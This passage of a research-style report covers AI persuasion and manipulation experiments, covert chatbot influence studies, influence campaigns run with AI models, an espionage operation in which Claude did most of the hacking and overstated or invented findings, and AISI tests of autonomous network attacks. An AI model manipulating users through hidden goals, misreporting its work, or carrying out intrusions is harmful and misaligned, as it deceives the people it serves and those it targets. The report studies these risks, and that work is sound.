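All these experiments measured persuasion of any kind. A March 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues examined whether manipulation in particular makes a model more effective. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, and DeepMind had already used some of the results in that model's safety report in November 2025.

The study had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country the researchers ran one experiment on public policy, one on investing and one on health, which makes nine in all. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of similar size:

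- One group read cards with arguments favouring one side, and did not talk to an AI.
- Another talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- The third talked with a model that had a hidden goal and explicit directions to use manipulative cues.

Participants in the policy experiments considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Those in the finance experiments divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. Those in the health experiments chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers described the finance and health tasks as trials of new AI platforms, so participants had less reason to expect persuasion than the voters in Lin and colleagues'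 study.

The researchers' test for a changed belief depended on where a person started. People who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side had to move at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, so a person who began at 60 had to reach 80. People who leaned the other way had to cross the midpoint.

The participants could then act. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a smaller bonus on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

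The following percentages come from the participant counts in the study, combined across the three countries.

| Outcome in the direction the cards or model favoured | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI directed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
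| **Finance:** strengthened preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these comparisons as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. In finance, 316 people in the directed group strengthened their preference and 328 did not, while in the card group 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

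(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) ≈ 4.76

The share of people who changed nearly tripled, from 17% to 49%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the cards worked better than the AI. For donations in the policy experiments, the directed model's odds ratio was 1.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.58. Because this range includes 1, the model may have had no effect on donations.

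### More manipulation, little more effect

The model directed to manipulate used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model that had only a hidden goal. Yet in the policy experiments, the two did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Both changed more beliefs and got more people to sign petitions than the cards did.

A small difference could still exist. The directed model strengthened beliefs about one percentage point more often. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the participant counts, runs from four points less often to six points more often. Most of the directed model's replies contained no manipulative cue, so both groups mainly read ordinary arguments. The experiment is evidence that some extra manipulation adds little to a persuasive conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about conversations that are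 mostly manipulation.

Some cues may also have backfired. People who faced appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged. Those who faced attacks on an out-group, or attempts to make them distrust other sources of information, were more likely to change their beliefs. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. A model might use guilt mainly on people who are already resisting it, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

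The study also had no group that talked with an honest, even-handed AI. The comparison with the cards therefore combines the effects of a conversation, a one-sided argument and whatever manipulation the model used. For Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, even a large odds ratio would not show that manipulation had caused the change.

The results for finance and health differed from those for policy. In finance, the directed model strengthened the preferences of 49% of people and the model with only a hidden goal 42%, a statistically significant difference. In health, the directed model did better on both measures of belief, and the other model strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown how many the finance and health participants saw. The results therefore don't establish that manipulation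 works better on those topics than on politics.

The health results could also easily have a simpler explanation that involves no effect from manipulative cues: the chatbot was unimpressive and the cards were unusually persuasive. Participants rated the model with only a hidden goal 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and the directed model 3.3, while both scored above 4 in the policy experiments. The health cards, which imitated reviews by other users, strengthened 58% of preferences, compared with 17% for the finance cards.

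India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States did not differ significantly in more than half of theirs. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to sign a petition, ask for advice or part with money, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. But the researchers combined all three groups for these comparisons, including the people who read cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to take such actions whatever they had read or heard. The policies and payments also varied by country. The results therefore do not show that Indians are easier for an AI to manipulate, but they are a good reason not to assume that British or American findings apply in India.

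The cue rates depend on an AI judge, a language model that checked each reply for the eight cues. The judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set full of borderline cases. Experts also labelled a small number of difficult replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with ordinary people.

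DeepMind's researchers take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than laypeople are. They may be right, but agreement of 0.15 is very low and suggests that people do not share a clear idea of what counts as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, since the same judge produced both figures, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

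### Whether a model will try

Other researchers leave out human participants and test only whether models try to persuade or manipulate. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this in its 2025 Attempt to Persuade evaluation. One model plays the persuader, another plays the person, and a third judges whether the persuader is trying to change the other's mind. The topics range from ordinary political disputes to conspiracy theories and clearly harmful acts. Many models often argued for harmful positions.

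This kind of test can reveal weak safeguards quickly without exposing anyone to harmful arguments. A model that consistently refuses cannot persuade anyone, so its refusals are informative even without human participants. When a model complies, the test does not show whether a person would have been convinced.

Models' willingness to manipulate also varies with the situation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six simulated settings. Depending on the setting, the model sold a defective product, bargained over tokens, argued for a false claim in front of a jury of models, shared resources with other villagers, rated candidates for a committee, or sorted a manager's email. In each setting, the researchers varied how far the instructions allowed manipulation, how large the reward was, and how much the model needed to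 manipulate to succeed.

They then ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each of the first five settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. If manipulation were a stable trait, the rankings would have been similar. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling. With only six models, a single pair of rankings can disagree by chance, so the study cannot rule out a weak general tendency, but it does show that a developer should not generalise from one setting to the rest.

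The causes differed too. Instructions and rewards made the most difference in settings that involved promises or actions, such as bargaining. When the model had to misrepresent facts, as in selling, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered more. The researchers predicted that the email task would belong to the first group, and the results for all six models matched that prediction.

Some of the scores measure something broader than manipulation. The village score is the share of its tokens that a model keeps for itself, which could simply reflect selfishness. The committee score compares the model's private ratings of a favoured candidate and similar rivals before any discussion, so it measures bias before the model has influenced anyone. Zaman and colleagues use fixed rules to avoid relying on an unreliable AI judge, but some of these rules measure the intended concept less directly.

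Simulated people can also distort results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with role-playing models, the directed model used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies, more than twice the rate in conversations with people. The rate for the model with only a hidden goal rose from 8.8% to 22.3%. The researchers suggest that simulated users behave differently from people in conversation. Akbulut's team was also free to make the model more aggressive when no real person would read its replies.

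### Lasting, repeated and covert influence

The influence people fear most is a trusted assistant quietly pushing its users in one direction for months, which differs from a persuasive conversation in a survey. There is fairly good evidence that the effects of such conversations last at least a few weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, close to the third that Lin and colleagues found. In Costello and colleagues' debunking study, the change lasted for two months. No one knows how long any of these changes last beyond that.

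The first serious test of repeated, covert influence came in late 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned people to different versions for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others behaved normally. At the end, some of the people who had used a normal version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

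Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that if the policy had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have changed the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The main obstacle was a lack of chances to bring up the policy. In the covert group, 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to jobs and money and later added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. The estimated effect was also small among those who did receive a persuasive message, at only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. The effect did not clearly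 grow from week to week, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more chances to bring up the policy were no more persuaded than the rest.

Covert persuasion also had a downside for the chatbot's provider. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Both problems would probably have been worse if the chatbot had argued harder.

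This is the best evidence so far that survey experiments overstate how much a chatbot could change political opinion in everyday use. Velez and colleagues do not conclude that such influence is harmless, since one percentage point could decide a close election. They also changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training could add several points.

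Another experiment on the same platform is more worrying. Before the main study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. Slanted answers therefore did shift opinion when the conversation was already about the subject.

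People rarely ask chatbots about a universal basic income, but they do ask about money and health, so the model doesn't have to introduce those subjects itself. Akbulut and colleagues' finance results came from this kind of situation, in which people wanted help with a choice and the model's goal was hidden from them. The participants were deciding about imaginary savings and a bonus of about a dollar, in one session, with an assistant they had never used before. No experiment has yet combined a hidden goal, a familiar assistant and a decision that matters to the user.

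## 2024 to 2026: recorded influence campaigns and AI-assisted attacks

Since 2024, AI companies have regularly published reports on users they caught running influence campaigns or attacking computer networks. Unlike most laboratory tests, these reports show how people with a real motive fare when they have to find an audience or get past a network's defenders. But they have no control group, and they cover only the users a company noticed.

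### How developers find misuse

Companies use automated filters to flag suspicious activity and investigators to follow it up. They ban the accounts, share their findings with governments and other companies, and publish some of the cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

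A developer can see a campaign's drafts and instructions, while a social media platform sees only the finished posts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI described a Chinese operator who used ChatGPT to write short comments and long Spanish-language articles attacking the United States. Latin American news outlets published the articles. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said the company could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operator used AI.

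Some operators also reveal themselves by using a chatbot for office work. A person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help the same person plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

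A refusal like this closes off only one company's service. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only part of it. If operators run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no developer sees what they do with it. Some attackers use access stolen from paying customers, so their activity looks like the customers' own.

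The number of cases is a poor measure of misuse because it also depends on the share of operations that investigators detect. If a company caught 20% of operations one year and 30% the next, its count would rise from 20 to 30 even if there were 100 operations each year. Nobody knows the actual detection rates. The published cases are also unrepresentative, since companies tend to choose striking ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) were its most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

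### A front research centre and seven invented journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It appears to have controlled an organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published was their original research rather than AI-generated text.

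The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

In reports on their most successful operation, the operators wrote that they had emailed schools in May 2026, posing as an education authority in Lima, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

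The press coverage is public, but the operators' claim to have caused it comes from their own reports. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Even if they did cause the coverage, AI probably made little difference, because anyone could write such an email in a few minutes.

The Iranian group relied on ChatGPT more heavily. It invented seven journalists and used the model to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, mostly small and medium-sized. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though that figure does not show how many people read the articles.

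The same group also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles and comments came from the same operators and model, but only the articles had editors willing to publish them and outlets with existing readers. The articles were also longer and more polished, so distribution may not explain the whole difference in reception.

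### How investigators grade reach

OpenAI and Anthropic grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020. It has six categories.

| Category | What the campaign has achieved | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts on one platform, confined to one community | |
| 2 | Spread to real communities on one platform, or posts on several platforms without such spread | The Iranian group's comments |
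| 3 | Posts on several platforms, with spread to real communities | A Russian campaign promoting an invented research institute |
| 4 | Coverage beyond social media, such as in news outlets | The Iranian group's articles |
| 5 | Amplification by a politician, celebrity or other prominent person | The Russian group's campaign in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | |

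The Latin American campaign was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5. The rating depends on who reacted, so one politician's remark can raise a campaign's category even if few people hear it. The rating also does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so a Category 2 campaign can have more effect on opinion than a Category 5 campaign.

Companies may also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put a network of about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters in Category 2 because it had found no spread to real communities. It put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, although it had found no evidence of an audience beyond them. The Bangladeshi operation seems to belong in Category 2 by the standard Anthropic used for Malaysia.

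The Russian campaign in the table's third row came to light in August 2026. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly an expert community based in Israel. The institute published research papers and a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia, and listed experts who had never heard of it. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category 3. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) that most of its posts received few views. She was more concerned that the operators had built a plausible institution and that AI helped them promote it in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns.

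The Burke campaign had a fake institution and fluent text, but it did not reach as far as the Iranian articles, which appeared in outlets that people already read. Across the 30 cases in OpenAI's record, campaigns that placed material in real news outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

### Why cheaper text may change little

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. All three of their reasons concern its readers more than its writers.

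False stories were already plentiful before AI could write them. Most people saw few of them, and the small minority who read a lot of misinformation often went looking for it. Someone with time for ten articles a day still reads ten when the supply grows tenfold. Better fakes may not help much either, since propagandists could already make convincing ones and often succeeded with crude ones. Personalised messages still have to reach their targets, and there was only weak evidence that personalisation makes them much more persuasive.

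Costs support the same argument. If writing takes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, a model that writes for free reduces total spending by at most a fifth.

The argument has held up well against the cases published since. Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helped operators produce and translate more material but did not solve their main problem, getting it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI similarly found in February 2026 that engagement depended largely on reach and the size of the accounts involved, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models*. Experiments on personalisation since 2023 have also mostly supported Simon and his colleagues. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, even a chatbot that people were already using had little covert effect on their politics.

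Developers can study only the campaigns they catch, and unsuccessful campaigns may be easier to catch because their methods are clumsy. A successful campaign might look like ordinary public debate. This doesn't show that undetected successful campaigns exist, but it makes the many recorded failures weaker evidence that influence campaigns usually fail.

### What small teams can now do

Simon and his colleagues asked whether AI would make misinformation more influential overall. AI could also change who can run a campaign, even if the average campaign still has little effect.

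One person in a rural district of Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party then out of power. One program requested the material in fixed batches, and another scheduled YouTube videos. Anthropic found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for the work. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts meant to promote them to a single Claude account.

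Both operations produced an amount of material that would once have required a staff. Neither case shows that the material persuaded anyone, and Anthropic did not measure uplift in the strict sense. But even without an experiment, it is fairly clear that one person could not have written so much in Bengali so quickly without AI.

AI may matter more to organisations that already have an audience. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, and another worked on captions and scripts for live television. Their employers already had channels and viewers, so they did not face the problem Nimmo described. The published material that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air. Anthropic could not tell what share of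 the outlets' output came from Claude.

Better writing can also help a campaign get distribution. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian group write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish its work, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. If he is right, producing text and finding an audience are less separate problems than the sceptical argument assumes, because an editor is more likely to reject an article in broken English.

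Other campaigns have used AI agents to distribute posts as well as write them. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran, and two private companies in Israel, had built agents from open-weight Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Because the models were open-weight, their developers could not have shut the agents down.

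US officials and researchers called the campaigns crude. The Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans, had nearly 80,000 followers (The Express Tribune, *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns*, 2026), but it is unclear how many followers were real people or paid attention. IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, told the newspaper that it had been doing defensive research. Its co-founder said that it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had not been very successful (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The company had an obvious reason to play down the effect, although the comments in OpenAI's Iranian case did just as badly.

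The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI-generated content could match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. The later cases make such use look more common, though records of bans cannot show by how much. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but still treated the effect on public opinion as an open question.

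The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about reach so far. Their argument is weaker for state broadcasters and other groups that already have audiences. It is also weaker for local politics, where one person can now produce a whole campaign and few journalists or researchers are looking for it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Automation can have a more direct effect on cyberattacks than on influence campaigns, because an intruder in a computer network does not need an audience. In November 2025, Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it had stopped an operation in which Claude had done most of the work. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had deceived Claude about the purpose of its requests. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions,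 chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points, such as to approve the move from studying a system to attacking it.

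If these percentages represent working time, people still had to supply 10 to 20% of it, and the same staff could run

1 / 0.20 = 5 to 1 / 0.10 = 10

times as many operations. This is the throughput uplift that Rodriguez and colleagues described. The real gain was probably smaller because someone had to check Claude's work. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

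Several security specialists doubted the account. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that the attackers had not invented anything new. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence that would let defenders look for the same intruders or check its account. Critics noted that the group had succeeded against only a few of its targets.

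The objection about the lack of published evidence was serious, because outsiders could not verify the 80 to 90% figure and Anthropic did not fully explain how it had reached it. The low success rate is weaker evidence that the danger was small, since an espionage group can benefit greatly from a few break-ins. The use of familiar methods is not reassuring either if AI lets the same people apply them to more targets. Tentler's doubt about what the models could do looks weakest now, given the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

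### From a state group to lone attackers

By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers of every type it investigated using AI to carry out or coordinate attacks while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Most of the cyber operations it described worked this way. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

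A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work in one part of that operation.

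Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's case is good evidence for this. The students' and ShinyHunters cases are weaker evidence, because one of the students had worked at a security company and the ShinyHunters affiliates were experienced criminals. Anthropic judged uplift by how much AI had added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it had no similar attackers working without AI for comparison. It also has some interest in describing its models as powerful and its investigators as effective.

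Anthropic's September account is easier to check than the one from 2025 because the company published technical data about several of the operations, and Microsoft had independently described part of a Russian espionage campaign in July. But outside researchers can confirm a break-in more easily than how much of it the AI did, because the record of the AI's work is on Anthropic's servers.

### Malicious software that consults a model

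While the AI agents in these cases worked from outside the victim's network, the malicious programs that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025 were designed to query a model from the infected computer. One used Gemini to rewrite its code so that security software would be less likely to recognise it. This program was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with it. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence used another program against Ukraine. It queried an open-weight model, hosted by an outside service, to generate commands for collecting information, and was the first program of this kind that Google had seen in a live operation.

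The second program shows that attackers could use the technique in practice, but not that it gave them much of an advantage. Its tasks were routine, and its developers could have written the commands in advance. It also depended on an outside service, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was right to call such software experimental, even though one example had already been used.

The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to detect its tools, and to rebuild any that had been detected. The agents ran on the attackers' side, so the malware itself did not have to consult a model. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attackers have to replace it. Anthropic warned that capable groups could now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can learn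 to recognise them.

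## Late 2025 to December 2026: measuring attacks carried out by AI alone

People still directed most of the attacks that Anthropic described in September 2026, and records of such attacks can't show how far a model would get without help. To find out, testers give a model a goal and a simulated target, then leave it to work alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, and now has models attack whole simulated networks.

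### Measuring ability in human time

A percentage of puzzles solved is hard to compare across tests, since it depends on which puzzles the testers chose. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It explained its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The estimate comes from a suite of narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Some tasks involve attacking a website, and others involve reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI assigns every task the time an expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It runs a model on the whole suite and works out the task length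 at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

Suppose a model solves 95% of five-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 16 minutes, no matter how long the model takes to finish them. Human time and model time can differ greatly. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while an expert might need about 12 hours.

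The success rate matters because a real attack has many steps. If an attack needs ten steps and a model has an 80% chance at each, its chance of completing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If a model has a 50% chance of success at each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. The real chance would be higher because a model can often retry a failed step, but a model that succeeds only half the time is still much less useful than a more reliable one to someone who wants a whole attack to run unattended.

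AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, usually short words or parts of words. Without a fixed limit, a newer model might score higher only because the testers let it work longer. The limit makes results comparable over time, but the results understate what models can do, because a well-funded attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI itself allows up to 100 million when it tests models on simulated networks.

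AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that under this cap the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite.

### Two doubling times and no forecast

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. If a horizon *H* doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

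*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth gives

16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes, or 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes

After two years, the results are about two hours and about nine hours, so a disagreement that looks modest at first becomes large.

These figures illustrate what the doubling times mean and are not predictions. AISI wrote that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and in fact it nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time in three months. AISI also fits the curve to the most capable models of each period, and Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best at hacking when it came out.

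The estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the horizon after a year between 84 and 122 minutes. METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement makes it more likely that AISI measured past progress correctly, but it does not show whether the pace will continue. A new training method could speed progress up, and a shortage of computing power could slow it down. Two models that appeared in April 2026 were already far above both trends.

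### How the measure ran out

The two models were GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI could not say how far above the trends they were, because its tasks had become too easy for them. Six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

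To find a time horizon, testers need tasks long enough for a model's success rate to fall to 80%. If the model still succeeds on the longest tasks, they can only say that its horizon is probably longer than those tasks. AISI could make a rough estimate only with the cap, because without it success rates were too high to calculate horizons. For the newest models, the estimates had therefore come to depend on the cap as well as on ability.

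Six tasks were also too few to establish even that much with confidence. A model with a true success rate of 80% on tasks of this length would solve all six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 26%). If each task counts as one trial, the model would have to solve 14 out of 14 before chance became an unlikely explanation (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4%). Repeated attempts at the same six tasks do not help, because they measure only how reliably the model solves those six.

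The human times for these tasks were also uncertain, because AISI had timed few people on them. If experts could finish an "eight-hour" task in five hours, any horizon based on it would be too long by the same proportion.

AISI sorts its wider set of tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, with the top level requiring ten years or more. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at the most difficult tasks and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. This was fast progress, since no model had completed any expert-level task before April 2025. A long task can be tedious for a person but simple for a model, and a short one may depend on an insight the model lacks. By spring 2026, the suite could still distinguish between models by the difficulty of the tasks they completed, but no longer by the length.

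### Two simulated networks

In February 2025, AISI was already replacing self-contained exercises with its own cyber ranges. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, published that month, described the exercises as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that attackers face.

"The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

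*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on both ranges. AISI added results for the April 2026 models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and later posts. The table gives results for "The Last Ones".

| Model | Token limit per run | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs that completed all 32 |
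|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

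The number of steps completed can overstate how close a model came to finishing. The best run by any of the first seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%, so the remaining steps were the slower ones. AISI has since raised its estimate of the total to 20 hours, which shows how rough an expert's estimate can be. Most tasks in the time-horizon suite rely on such estimates.

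Ten runs is also a small sample. If Mythos Preview's true success rate had been 45% throughout, three successes in one set of ten and six in another would not be surprising. The results on "Cooling Tower" are better evidence that the newer version had improved. The first version never finished that range, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Up to February 2026, the best models had completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps.

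AISI cautioned that Mythos Preview's earlier failures on "Cooling Tower" gave little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. The improvement between versions also matters because the model's name stayed the same. A developer or regulator who relies on a test of an early version could miss a significant increase in ability before or after the model's public release.

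### What a larger budget buys

More computing power at the time of the attack also improved the results. AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six. The gains had not levelled off at 100 million.

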